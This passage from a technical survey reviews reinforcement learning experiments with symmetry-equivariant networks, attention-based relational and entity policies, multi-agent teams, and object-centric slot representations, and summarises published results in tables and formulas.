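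where L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g its output. The result always satisfies the condition for equivariance, K_g W = W L_g, and weights that already satisfy it come out unchanged. To build a layer, their program symmetrises many random matrices and extracts a minimal set from which it can assemble every permitted matrix. Training then adjusts only the proportions in which the layer mixes these. Designers had mostly derived such layers by hand for each new symmetry.

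Hidden layers need a further convention because it isn't obvious how mirroring the input should change an internal feature. The usual choice for a two-member group is to arrange the features in pairs, so that mirroring the input swaps the members of each pair. The weights connecting a pair in one layer to a pair in the next then form a block with rows (p, q) and (q, p), which again has two free weights instead of four. The nonlinearity between layers acts on each feature separately, so it preserves the swap, and a whole stack of such layers is equivariant.

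To respect quarter turns of an image, the layer applies each filter in four orientations. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the four response maps turn with it and trade places. In one of van der Pol and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary network's first layer has 16 filters, while the symmetric network's has 8 filters in four orientations, producing 32 maps. The two networks have a similar number of trainable weights overall, but the symmetric one does more computation per step.

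### Cart-pole, a chase, Pong and Breakout

Van der Pol and colleagues compared symmetric and ordinary networks on four tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each network.

| Task | Symmetry | Runs per setting | Outcome for the symmetric network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Left-right mirror | 25 | Learned faster |
| Chasing prey on a 7 × 7 grid | Quarter turns | 20 | Learned faster |
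| Pong | Top-bottom mirror | 15 | Learned faster |
| Breakout | Left-right mirror | 14 | Learned slightly faster |

The learning speeds are given as curves without step counts, which show the direction of the effect but not its size. The Pong curves cover only the first 15 million frames, while typical training runs last 50 to 200 million, so they show early learning rather than the final score.

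Composing weights from a fixed set of matrices changes how training moves through the possible solutions, and this alone might speed up learning. As a control, van der Pol and colleagues built one network from random matrices and another from matrices chosen to exclude the symmetric ones. Both learned more slowly than the symmetric network. The non-symmetric network beat the random one on cart-pole and Pong, and they have no explanation for why.

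In the networks for Pong and Breakout, only the convolutional layers were symmetric, and the layers after them were ordinary. Van der Pol and colleagues suggest that these final layers may have undone some of the benefit in Breakout. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same design worked well in Pong. The researchers also had to remove two decorative blocks from the bottom corners of the Breakout screen to make it symmetric.

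Pong also provides a first comparison with data augmentation. One baseline agent mirrored its experience at random. Another passed both the screen and its mirror image through an ordinary network, mapped the mirrored screen's policy back to the original actions, and averaged the two policies. The symmetric network learned faster than both, even though its ordinary final layers allow its policy to deviate from the symmetry, while the averaged policy is exactly equivariant. Exact symmetry in the output therefore can't explain the faster learning. Van der Pol and colleagues attribute it to shared weights, since augmentation enlarges the dataset but doesn't make the network reuse its features.

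### Robot arms that work in any direction

A robot arm over a table has a richer symmetry, because if the whole scene rotates by some angle, the correct movement rotates by the same angle. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, built this symmetry into agents that control a simulated arm from an overhead depth image. SO(2) is the group of all rotations in a plane, which they approximate with four or eight evenly spaced rotations.

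The image is centred on the gripper. An action sets the gripper's opening, its horizontal movement, its change in height and its twist. Rotating the image rotates the horizontal movement but does not change the other three. The DQN agent has nine possible horizontal moves, including staying put, and outputs their Q-values as a 3 × 3 map with 18 channels, one for each combination of the other settings. The map rotates with the image when the image is rotated by 90 degrees.

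For continuous movements, Wang and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate their Q-values. The actor has to be equivariant and the critic invariant. If the critic's last layer is linear, it can be invariant to turning the scene and action together only by adding up the rotated copies of each feature with equal weight. Its output then also stays the same when the scene turns alone. In cart-pole, for example, the critic would assign a push to the right the same value whichever way the pole leaned. They avoided this by taking the maximum over the rotated copies instead of a weighted sum.

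The tasks gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the DQN experiments, which began with 100 demonstrations, the agents were tested on pulling blocks together, picking up objects and opening a drawer. On all three tasks, the equivariant agent learned faster than every baseline and performed better at the end of training. The plain convolutional baseline had 3.9 million weights and the equivariant agent had 2.6 million, so extra capacity doesn't explain the result.

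The gap was wider with SAC and 20 demonstrations. Only the equivariant agent learned to pick up objects and open the drawer. One other agent, FERM, also learned to pull the blocks together. FERM combines randomly cropped images with an extra training objective that makes the features of two crops of the same image agree. On four further tasks, where the agents also learned to imitate the demonstrated actions, the equivariant agent did best on all four and was the only one to solve three of them. Each curve averages only four runs, but lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the difference between solving a task and failing it.

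Additional tests help explain the gain. Networks equivariant to eight rotations generally beat those equivariant to four, which beat those equivariant to two. Making only the actor equivariant helped more than making only the critic equivariant in five of six tasks, and making both equivariant was always best. When Wang and colleagues fixed the orientation of the objects in both training and testing, the gain shrank, as the theory predicts.

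### What a constraint adds to augmented data

The best-known augmentation methods in image-based reinforcement learning shift the image slightly. DrQ shifts each image by up to four pixels and averages its value estimates over two shifted copies, while RAD crops each image at random. Both treat the altered image as equivalent to the original and leave the action unchanged, so they can teach a network to ignore small shifts but not to rotate its action when the scene rotates. Outperforming them in their standard form is therefore a weak test of whether it is better to build the symmetry into the network or to teach it through augmented data.

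Wang and colleagues also ran the stronger test. In the SAC experiments above, every agent, including the plain convolutional one, stored four randomly rotated copies of each new experience, with the action rotated to match. They also built versions of RAD and DrQ that rotate the image and action together instead of cropping or shifting the image. The equivariant agent still outperformed all the others. The modified RAD and DrQ performed worse when they also stored rotated copies, which Wang and colleagues attributed to redundant augmentation.

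An augmented network has to use training time and capacity to learn the symmetry. To test the benefit of building the symmetry in, Wang and colleagues trained agents on objects in a single orientation, without rotated copies, and then tested them on objects in random orientations. Only the equivariant agent handled the new orientations. However, this compares the constraint with having no knowledge of rotation, since a network trained on rotated copies would have seen those orientations.

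The symmetry constraint and data augmentation also work together. A network built for eight rotations is exactly equivariant only at multiples of 45 degrees, and the equivariant SAC agent learned to handle the angles in between partly from the same rotated copies of the data as the agents it was compared with.

Standardising the input also enforces the symmetry exactly, and it worked as well as an equivariant network on the Rubik's cube. But it requires a reliable way to choose the standard position, which is easy for a cube and harder for a cluttered table.

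### Learning to grasp on a physical robot

Without using simulation or earlier data, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to pick up objects in *Sample Efficient Grasp Learning Using Equivariant Models*. The arm made 600 attempts in about an hour and a half. Earlier systems trained on physical robots had used 50,000 attempts over 700 hours, or 580,000 over 800 hours.

The agent views a tray from above and picks a position and an angle for the gripper. The first network scores every pixel and has symmetry under quarter turns and reflections built in. The second takes a small patch around the chosen pixel and scores the possible angles. A two-fingered gripper turned by 180 degrees makes the same grasp, so the second network treats opposite angles as one and scores 8 angles instead of 16.

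The task is simpler than most in reinforcement learning because each attempt is a complete episode with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent never has to work out which of many earlier actions led to success, so the figure of 600 attempts does not carry over to tasks with many steps. In the SAC experiments, even the equivariant agent began with demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues compared their agent with two earlier grasping networks, VPG and FC-GQ-CNN. After each grasp, they added eight updates on randomly moved and rotated data for the two earlier networks. After 600 attempts they froze all three and tested them on objects that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives success rates with standard errors, from four training runs with 100 test grasps each.

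| Agent | Easier objects | Harder objects |
|---|---|---|
| VPG with augmentation | 61.8 ± 3.6% | 52.5 ± 5.3% |
| FC-GQ-CNN with augmentation | 82.8 ± 1.7% | 74.3 ± 3.0% |
| Equivariant agent | 95.0 ± 1.5% | 87.0 ± 1.9% |

On the easier objects, the equivariant agent failed on 5% of grasps and the better rival on about 17%. Symmetry explains only part of this gap, because the equivariant agent also had a different training objective, a different exploration method and its own augmented data. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues removed the components one at a time. Each removal reduced performance, and replacing the equivariant layers with ordinary convolutions reduced it most. A network with augmentation in place of equivariant layers recovered only part of that loss.

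The clearest estimate of the data saved comes from simulation, where the equivariant agent grasped at least as well after 150 attempts as any competing agent did after 1,500. This is at least a tenfold saving at that level of performance, though it again reflects all the changes combined.

### Whether the advantage lasts

After 1,500 simulated attempts, the equivariant agent was still ahead, at 93.9%. Zhu and colleagues note, however, that other grasping systems reach similar rates, in the low to middle nineties, some after training on millions of simulated grasps. The test conditions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the symmetry mainly reduces the data needed to reach this success rate rather than raising the rate. In a separate test, the equivariant network beat ordinary networks when trained on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 labelled images of grasps.

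*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) studies larger networks, but mostly for prediction. A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will develop, and a planner can use it to choose actions. In a simulated pushing task, an ordinary model with seven times as many weights as an equivariant one predicted about as well for orientations it had trained on. Outside that range, the ordinary model's error rose by orders of magnitude, while the equivariant model's error stayed exactly the same. A planner that used the ordinary model did 4 to 10 times worse in the unfamiliar orientations.

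More varied data can make up for much of it. In another of these experiments, an augmented model matched an equivariant one at predicting a single step, although its departure from exact symmetry never fell below about 0.0001. Even a departure that small can matter over many steps on a chaotic system, where small errors grow by a constant factor at each step. If errors grow by 10% a step, a departure of 0.0001 reaches 0.01 after about 48 steps and 1 after about 97. An exactly equivariant model has no such departure, though it can still make ordinary prediction errors.

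This leaves open how the comparison would turn out for reinforcement learning agents with large networks and long training. The robot agents that Wang, Walters and Platt tested had only two to four million weights. Their results and the grasping results support using exact constraints when experience is scarce, but they are weak evidence about what happens when it is plentiful.

### Detecting where a symmetry fails

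Most real tasks are only partly symmetric. A camera that looks at the table from the side distorts a rotated scene, and the robot's arm, if it is in view, doesn't turn with the objects. Sometimes the symmetry holds for quantities that the agent doesn't observe directly. In *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems*, roadside radio stations receive images and radio measurements, but the rotation symmetry concerns the positions of the vehicles. The stations therefore estimate the positions and pass them to an equivariant policy, which performed more than 50% better than standard approaches.

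Chang and colleagues address tasks where the symmetry holds in some places and fails in others. Their agent keeps an equivariant network and an ordinary one and switches between them. It decides where to switch by training two more networks, one equivariant and one unconstrained, to predict what happens after each action, and measuring how far their predictions differ.

Suppose a move is possible in three of the four rotated versions of a situation, but an obstacle blocks it in the fourth. The equivariant predictor has to treat all four alike, so if the agent meets them equally often, the predictor learns a 75% chance of moving and a 25% chance of staying put. The unconstrained predictor can learn the correct outcome for each version. If it does, the disagreement between the two, measured as the share of probability they assign differently, is 0.25 in the three open cases and 0.75 in the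 blocked one.

The agent flags state-action pairs whose disagreement is unusually high, for instance more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Another network, the gate, learns to predict these flags. For a pair (s, a), the gate's output λ is 0 or 1, and the agent's Q-value is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\lambda)\,Q_E(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_N(s,a)$$

where Q_E comes from the equivariant network and Q_N from the ordinary one. With continuous actions, the actor has a simpler gate that depends only on the state. It aims to switch to the ordinary policy if any action in that state looks asymmetric.

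The gate also tightens the error bound for a wrong symmetry. The largest possible error in the best Q-values falls from the largest δ divided by 1 − γ to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\,(1-\lambda(s,a))\,\delta(s,a)$$

A gate that flags every asymmetric pair reduces this error to zero. In the obstacle example, a threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 would flag only the blocked move, leaving a smaller error in the three open cases.

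Chang and colleagues compared their partially equivariant agents, PE-DQN and PE-SAC, with plain agents, strictly equivariant agents, and two methods that loosen the symmetry everywhere. One of those two methods, residual pathway priors (RPP), mixes equivariant and ordinary features in each layer.

On the 15 × 15 grid, PE-DQN matched the strict agent when there were no obstacles. With obstacles, it outperformed every other method, and its lead grew with the number of obstacles. The loosened methods did only slightly better than plain DQN. PE-DQN also performed best when half the obstacles became passable at a penalty of 0.5, which breaks the symmetry in the rewards rather than the movements. When 35% of moves went in an unintended direction, the strict agent did somewhat better than before, because random slips sometimes carried it past an obstacle, but PE-DQN still performed best. These results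 average five seeds over 100,000 steps.

The results for continuous control are more mixed.

| Task | Built-in symmetry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Mirror | PE-SAC learned fastest, plain SAC finished slightly higher |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Four-fold permutation of the legs | PE-SAC learned fastest and finished highest |
| Swimmer | Mirror, nearly exact | Strict and approximately equivariant agents finished highest |
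| Fetch Reach (arm moves to a point) | Rotations in space | PE-SAC, strict and approximately equivariant agents about equal |
| UR5e Reach (arm must also match an orientation) | Rotations in space | PE-SAC best, strict and approximately equivariant agents unstable or failed |

PE-SAC was clearly best in two of the five tasks. In Swimmer, where the symmetry is almost exact, the strict constraint worked better. The strongest evidence for switching comes from UR5e Reach, where joint limits, collisions and floor contact break the rotation symmetry so badly that the strict agent did not learn reliably. PE-SAC came to rely more on its ordinary network in that task.

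Part of the gain may come from having two networks rather than from detecting broken symmetry. Chang and colleagues replaced the gate with a fixed half-and-half mixture of the two Q-values. This did as well as the gate on Fetch Reach, and on Ant it learned erratically but eventually performed reasonably well. PE-SAC is also larger than the plain and strict agents, and its extra predictors and gates lengthen training. Sharing layers between the critics and the policy to save weights made learning much worse or stopped it altogether.

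The detector also needs some prior knowledge, since it works best when the designer knows roughly how common the asymmetries are. Flagging only the most extreme disagreements worked well on Ant, but Fetch Reach needed a much lower threshold. If something like gravity breaks the assumed symmetry nearly everywhere, the agent almost always uses its ordinary network and gains little over plain reinforcement learning.

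### How much asymmetry a model can tolerate

In *Certified World Models*, Wang measures how much asymmetry makes a strict symmetry constraint harmful in a world model. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale of how far the true dynamics depart from the assumed symmetry. This small margin is consistent with the finding that small departures grow over a long forecast.

The threshold is for prediction error, not reward, so a designer can't use it directly to predict when an equivariant policy will fail. An agent that observes its actual situation after every action can correct for a wrong forecast before the error grows. Its Q-values can still be wrong, but the errors affect behaviour only if they change which action has the highest Q-value.

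## Experiments with networks that relate the things in a scene

Many tasks depend on how particular things in a scene relate to one another, such as which key opens which lock or which cube blocks another. Relational networks usually use self-attention, which works on a list of entities. These may be patches of the image, objects cut out of the screen (as in the object-relative transformer), parts of a robot's body, or other agents.

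### Self-attention with three entities

A scene might contain a red ball, a red bin and a blue bin, where the ball belongs in the bin of its own colour. A list of numbers describes each entity. The network multiplies this list by each of three learned matrices to get three lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes which kind of entity is relevant to this one, the key encodes which kind of entity this one is, and the value holds the information the entity passes on.

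Suppose the ball's query is (2, 0) and the values are positions along a line.

| Entity | Key | Match with the ball's query | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Red bin | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.894 | 6 |
| Blue bin | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.053 | 2 |

To get each match, the network multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides by √d, where d is the length of a key (here 2), and applies the softmax function, which turns the three numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The weighted sum of the values is about 5.5, so the ball has picked up a number close to the red bin's position. The two bins go through the same steps with their own queries. For all entities together,

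$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values.

Most networks run several such comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small network then processes the results for each entity and adds them to the entity's old description, which completes one block. In a second block, another entity can receive information from the ball that the ball received from the bin in the first, so repeated blocks can follow chains of relations.

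The network applies the same matrices to every pair of entities, so whatever it learns about one ball and one bin applies to all balls and bins, and the list of entities can have any length. Shuffling the entities only shuffles the outputs. The distance between two entities has no effect unless their descriptions include positions, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution carries information only one cell further per layer.

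A network can safely ignore the order of entities when the task doesn't depend on it. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proved in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control* that the optimal Q-values in such tasks stay the same when the entities, each paired with its own goal, are reordered. The argument is the same as for any symmetric MDP, with reorderings as the symmetry group. Three entities have 6 orderings and six have 720, so the largest possible saving in data grows quickly with the number of entities.

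### Box-World

The founding experiment, by Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a puzzle they designed called Box-World. Keys and locked boxes are scattered at random in a room of 12 × 12 pixels. A key is one coloured pixel. A box is two adjacent pixels, one for the lock and one for the contents, and only a key of the lock's colour opens it. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem. Each key works once, so opening a box that doesn't lead to the gem makes the level unsolvable. The agent earns 10 for the gem and 1 for each correct box. If it opens a wrong box, it loses 1 and the level ends.

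The relational agent passed the image through two convolutional layers, tagged each cell of the result with its coordinates and treated every cell as an entity. It had to learn for itself which cells mattered. The control agent had three to six blocks of convolutions in place of the attention blocks. In training, the path to the gem was one to four boxes long. These are the shares of levels solved:

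| Levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| Path of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Path of 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Key-lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

One attention block was enough when the wrong branches were one box long. Branches of three boxes required more blocks, as one would expect if each block adds a link to the chain. In one head, each key's attention went mostly to the locks it could open, even when Zambaldi and colleagues replaced the colours with arbitrary codes so that a key and its lock no longer looked alike.

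The score of 13% may exaggerate the control agent's weakness. The "new" pairs had appeared in training, but only on wrong branches, where using one lost the agent a point and ended the level. The control agent may have learned to avoid those pairs. The results on longer paths don't have this problem.

The relational agent still needed a lot of training. *Grid-to-Graph* reports that the agent took 200 million to 1.4 billion steps to converge, and uses a smaller Box-World in its own experiments to make training feasible.

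Box-World fits the assumptions of self-attention almost perfectly, because a single relation, "opens", covers all 20 colours and the distance between key and lock is irrelevant. The experiment shows that the prior can produce large gains on tasks with this structure. It can't show how common such tasks are, because the puzzle was built to need the prior.

### Games that were not designed for the prior

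Zambaldi and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on seven mini-games from the strategy game StarCraft II, for 10 billion steps each. The table gives mean scores over 30 episodes.

| Mini-game | Relational | Control | Difference | Human grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 27 | 27 | 0% | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | +5% | 177 |
| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | +2% | 61 |
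| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | +3% | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 736 | 602 | +22% | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | −3% | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | +3% | 133 |

The relational agent clearly outscored the control in one game. Zambaldi and colleagues write that it did at least as well as the control in every game, but the control scored higher in Collect Minerals And Gas in their own results. Both agents beat earlier ones by far more than they differ from each other. In Defeat Zerglings And Banelings, for example, the best earlier agent scored 125. Most of the progress therefore came from what the two agents shared, including a better learning algorithm and longer training.

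A transfer test was inconclusive. Agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines had to do so with five. The best relational run transferred better than the control, but results varied widely between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

Convolutional networks can also solve puzzles that require planning if they repeat their computation. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced an agent with deliberately weak priors, which passes each observation through the same stack of convolutional memory layers several times before acting. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such agents outperform the planning agent MuZero at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and they improve when given extra computation. Sokoban boxes move only to neighbouring cells, which suits convolutions better than Box-World's matching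 of distant keys and locks. Even so, the poor results of the Box-World control don't show that convolutional agents in general can't plan.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, tested an attention policy modelled on Zambaldi's against a convolutional one on ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten seeds. On the training levels, attention scored higher in only three games, but on unseen levels it scored higher in seven. A third agent learned to switch off most of the connections between entities, with a target of 5% of the possible paths through the network. Four of the games show the range of outcomes (training levels → unseen levels):

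| Game | Convolutional | Attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | 4.11 → 3.71 | 9.74 → 8.88 | 9.75 → 9.11 |
| Dodgeball | 6.90 → 2.19 | 5.33 → 3.85 | 13.24 → 10.95 |
| Maze | 9.26 → 4.69 | 5.78 → 4.88 | 9.77 → 5.41 |
| Chaser | 7.80 → 6.12 | 3.19 → 2.71 | 9.33 → 8.73 |

In Maze, plain attention does almost as well on new levels as on training levels, mainly because it learned little in training. Sparse attention beat plain attention on unseen levels in all ten games and beat the convolutional policy in nine. Sparse attention helped a lot in Dodgeball, where the agent can mostly react to what is near it, but little in Maze, where nearly every wall matters. Apparently, a network that compares everything with everything has many ways to fit irrelevant details. All agents used the same training settings, and Horsch and colleagues note that tuning the settings for each game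 might narrow the gap between plain attention and convolution.

### Policies that start from a list of entities

Some agents receive the entities directly, as a list of positions and properties. Zhou and colleagues gave such lists to a simulated robot arm that had to push cubes to target positions and flip switches. They compared a fully connected network, self-attention, and a simpler design called Deep Sets, which processes each entity separately, adds up the results and computes an action from the sum. Like self-attention, Deep Sets ignores the order of the list, but it has no built-in step for comparing pairs of entities.

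All three networks learned the tasks with one entity. With three cubes, only the fully connected network failed. Deep Sets usually learned faster than attention, although attention did better on the three-cube task. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from treating entities alike and ignoring their order, rather than from comparing them. The pushing tasks may favour this result, because Zhou and colleagues turned off collisions between cubes, which left fewer interactions to learn.

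Attention did well in a task whose steps had to be done in order. After training separately on pushing two cubes and on stacking, the agents had to push one cube into place and then stack another on it. The attention policy succeeded 60% of the time with no further training. The fully connected network succeeded 5% of the time, though it had averaged above 35% on both training tasks.

Jankovics, Garcia Ortiz and Alonso (2022), in *Efficient entity-based reinforcement learning*, compared a convolutional agent with two agents that receive entities. One uses graph attention, in which entities exchange information. The other uses slot attention, which summarises the entities without letting them exchange information. In Pong, a simple colour-based program extracted the entities. The graph agent began to improve after about 500,000 steps and the convolutional agent after about 2 million. These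 are the mean rewards at the end of training:

| Task | Convolutional | Slot attention | Graph attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect candy, avoid poison | 358 | 233 | 342 |
| Collect candy, avoid moving fireballs | 528 | 283 | 580 |
| Trigger a dispenser, then fetch the candy | 66 | 190 | 438 |
| The dispenser task in a room five times as wide | −6 | −4 | −8 |
| Pong, after 5.5 million steps | −10.07 | −10.19 | 6.57 |

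The graph agent's lead over the convolutional one reflects two advantages, because it exchanges information between objects and also receives those objects ready-made. The slot-attention agent receives them too but does no better than the convolutional agent in Pong, which suggests that the exchange of information matters there. However, Jankovics and colleagues suspect that their slot-attention network was too small. No agent solved the dispenser task in the large room, where finding the candy takes much more exploration.

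### More objects than in training

A policy that accepts any number of objects can run on a scene with more objects than it trained on, but it may not perform well there. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on three cubes or switches and tested them on one to six. Deep Sets and attention both worked with most of the new numbers. Attention did poorly with a single object, perhaps because it had learned to depend on comparisons between objects.

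Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, proved a bound on the damage. They assume that the best Q-function itself has the form of an attention layer averaged over the objects. Suppose that, for every number of objects up to M, the learned Q-values are within ε of the correct ones and the attention weights within δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error with k additional objects is then at most

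$$3\varepsilon+\frac{3(M+k)+2}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

This grows only linearly with k, but the theorem requires k to be smaller than M, so training on three objects gives a guarantee for at most five. The attention weights also have to be very accurate. With five objects and γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.001 can add as much as 1.7 to the error, where values range from 0 to 100.

In the experiments, a separately pretrained network found the objects in camera images, and an attention policy learned to push three cubes to their goals. When the policy was tested with up to six cubes, its average return fell roughly linearly as cubes were added. It also sorted twelve cubes by colour around three goal positions. Both tests included more cubes than the theorem covers.

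Comparing objects helped when they got in each other's way. On a task with three adjacent goals, the attention policy succeeded 96% of the time when given exact positions, compared with 72% for SMORL, an earlier method that moves one object at a time.

### Selecting one rule and one other entity

Ordinary self-attention updates each entity with information from every other entity. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICMO, a network that instead pairs each entity with only one other. For each entity, one attention step picks one of several small networks, called rules, and another picks the other entity. The chosen rule then processes the pair. A memory combines the results over time with a written instruction, and its contents help determine the choice of the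 other entity.

The experiments tested ICMO in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "pick up the red box". For most levels, they held back certain combinations of colour and object from training, so an agent might have practised with red balls and blue boxes but never red boxes. Averaged over six levels, ICMO succeeded on 97% of the held-out instructions, against 76% for the best of the other networks. In a level that required visiting several objects in order, ICMO reached a lasting 90% success rate after about 3.5 million frames, while the next fastest network took 10.9 million. Each result averages only two seeds.

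Modularity accounts for only part of this. On the level that describes objects by location, success was 74% without the memory feedback and 98% with it. Without the feedback, average success on three levels was 85% when the instruction was merged with the view before the rules acted, and 90% when it entered at the memory.

### Teams of changing size

Other agents can be entities too, and the size of a robot team can change. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy called LEGO, trained on four agents that had to spread out over four landmarks without colliding. LEGO applies attention within each group of similar entities and describes positions relative to the agent's own location and direction of travel. In the table, LEGO and another symmetric network, SEGNN,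 were trained only on teams of four. MAPPO, a standard method with fully connected networks, was trained separately for each team size. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Agents and landmarks | LEGO | SEGNN | MAPPO, trained for this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10.6 | −47.9 | −9.2 |
| 3 | −23.8 | −148.2 | −43.4 |
| 4 (training size) | −44.0 | −84.3 | −135.0 |
| 5 | −79.8 | −282.9 | −216.3 |
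| 6 | −114.6 | −859.2 | −378.0 |

SEGNN accepts teams of any size and handles rotated and reordered inputs consistently, but it transferred badly, so these properties don't guarantee transfer. Attention alone wasn't enough either, since LEGO's graph network performed poorly with ordinary coordinates instead of relative ones, even at the team size it trained on.

*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) ran a similar test with larger maps, moving a pursuit policy without retraining from street maps of about 200 nodes to versions with 616 to 1,074 nodes. Average success over eight maps fell only from 81% to 77%, though on the larger maps a capture counted at a distance of two nodes instead of one.

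Using one policy for every agent reduces performance when agents have learned different roles. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), replacing four separately learned policies with copies of one of them reduced the team's reward by 7%.

Many designers let agents specialise by adding a learned label for each position in the list, which breaks the order symmetry. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, found that shuffling the list then changed about half of the actions in a team of three. A training penalty for order-dependence cut this to 20%, but all three agents then chose the same action 74% of the time, up from 19%. Identical outputs satisfy any test of order symmetry. In a single run with four agents, the penalty made them always choose the same action, yet the policy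 earned more reward than the one trained without it. Self-attention without such labels needs no penalty, because it respects the symmetry exactly and can still give different actions to agents in different situations.

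## Experiments with agents that see objects instead of pixels

The graph-attention agent that did well in Pong received a ready-made list of objects. An agent that sees only pixels must find the objects itself or rely on another program to do so. In Pong, a description of the objects needs only a dozen numbers, for the positions and speeds of two paddles and a ball. Such a description can help a great deal, but some agents given perfect object positions do worse than agents given pixels. The outcome depends on where the list of objects comes from, how the description expresses their positions, and how the policy combines them.

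### Where the objects come from

An Atari emulator keeps the positions of most objects in the game's memory, and a program called OCAtari can read them. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes OCAtari as listing each object's category, position, width and height. In Frogger, the list leaves out the boundary between river and road, the five home bases, the lives left, the time bar and the score. Reading memory requires no images or labels, but someone first has to work out where each game stores its data, and a robot with a camera has no such memory to read.

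A supervised detector learns to find objects from images that people have labelled. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the labelling by starting from Cutie or SAM2, segmentation networks already trained on other data, and adding a few annotated frames. To check that the extracted features still contain positions, the paper trains a small network on 10,000 frames of Boxing to redraw the screen from two lists of features, one for each boxer.

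The third option is to learn to identify objects from unlabelled images. The network divides each image among a set of slots (short lists of numbers), and each slot comes to describe one object.

### Slot attention step by step

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention, the best-known method of this kind, in 2020. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, use a version for video. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features and tags each location with its position. The slots start as random vectors. Each location n then supplies a key k and a value v, and each slot j supplies a query q, as in self-attention. The weights and the new content of each slot are

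$$w_{nj}=\frac{e^{k_n\cdot q_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l}e^{k_n\cdot q_l/\sqrt d}},\qquad u_j=\frac{\sum_n w_{nj}\,v_n}{\sum_n w_{nj}}$$

The weights at each location sum to 1 across the slots, unlike in ordinary self-attention, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the rest. Each slot then takes an average of the features at all locations, weighted by its share of each. A small network uses this average to update the slot, and the process repeats a few times.

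Suppose an image has two red patches with features (2, 0) and two blue ones with features (0, 2). One slot starts at (1, 0.5) and the other at (0.5, 1). For simplicity, this example omits the learned matrices and the division by √d, and replaces each slot with its weighted average of the patches. The first slot scores 2 with a red patch and the second scores 1, so the first slot gets 73% of each red patch. Its new content is (1.46, 0.54), which is closer to red. Its share of each red patch rises to 86% and then 95% over the next two rounds, while the other slot's share of each blue patch rises by the same amount.

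The network learns useful features by redrawing the image. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, then blends the pictures according to the masks. Training reduces the difference between the result and the original. Each slot can hold only a little information, which favours using it for a single coherent thing. In video, the slots for each frame start from those of the previous frame, which helps each slot stay with the same object.

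A slot may not match what a person would call an object. The method can split one object between two slots, or fill a spare slot with something irrelevant such as the horizon. Brown and Berseth (2025), in *SegDAC*, also criticize most such methods for using a fixed number of slots, having to reconstruct images and adding extra training objectives. Their agent works directly with a varying number of segmented objects. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a model that adds and removes objects as it plays.

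### The data that a step count leaves out

| Source of objects | Labels | Data needed beforehand | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | None, but a hand-made guide to each game's memory | None | Needs access to the program's internal state |
| Supervised detector | Objects marked in images | Labelled images, or a pretrained network and a few labelled frames | May miss unfamiliar objects |
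| Learned slots | None | Many images, often from earlier play | May split or merge objects |

The step count leaves out any pretraining. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 2 million steps, but their slot networks had already trained on 1 million images. For the two-dimensional tasks, a program generated these images by placing shapes at random, and four tasks shared one set. For a robot task, the images came from random actions in the task itself, and counting them as steps raises the total from 2 million to 3 million.

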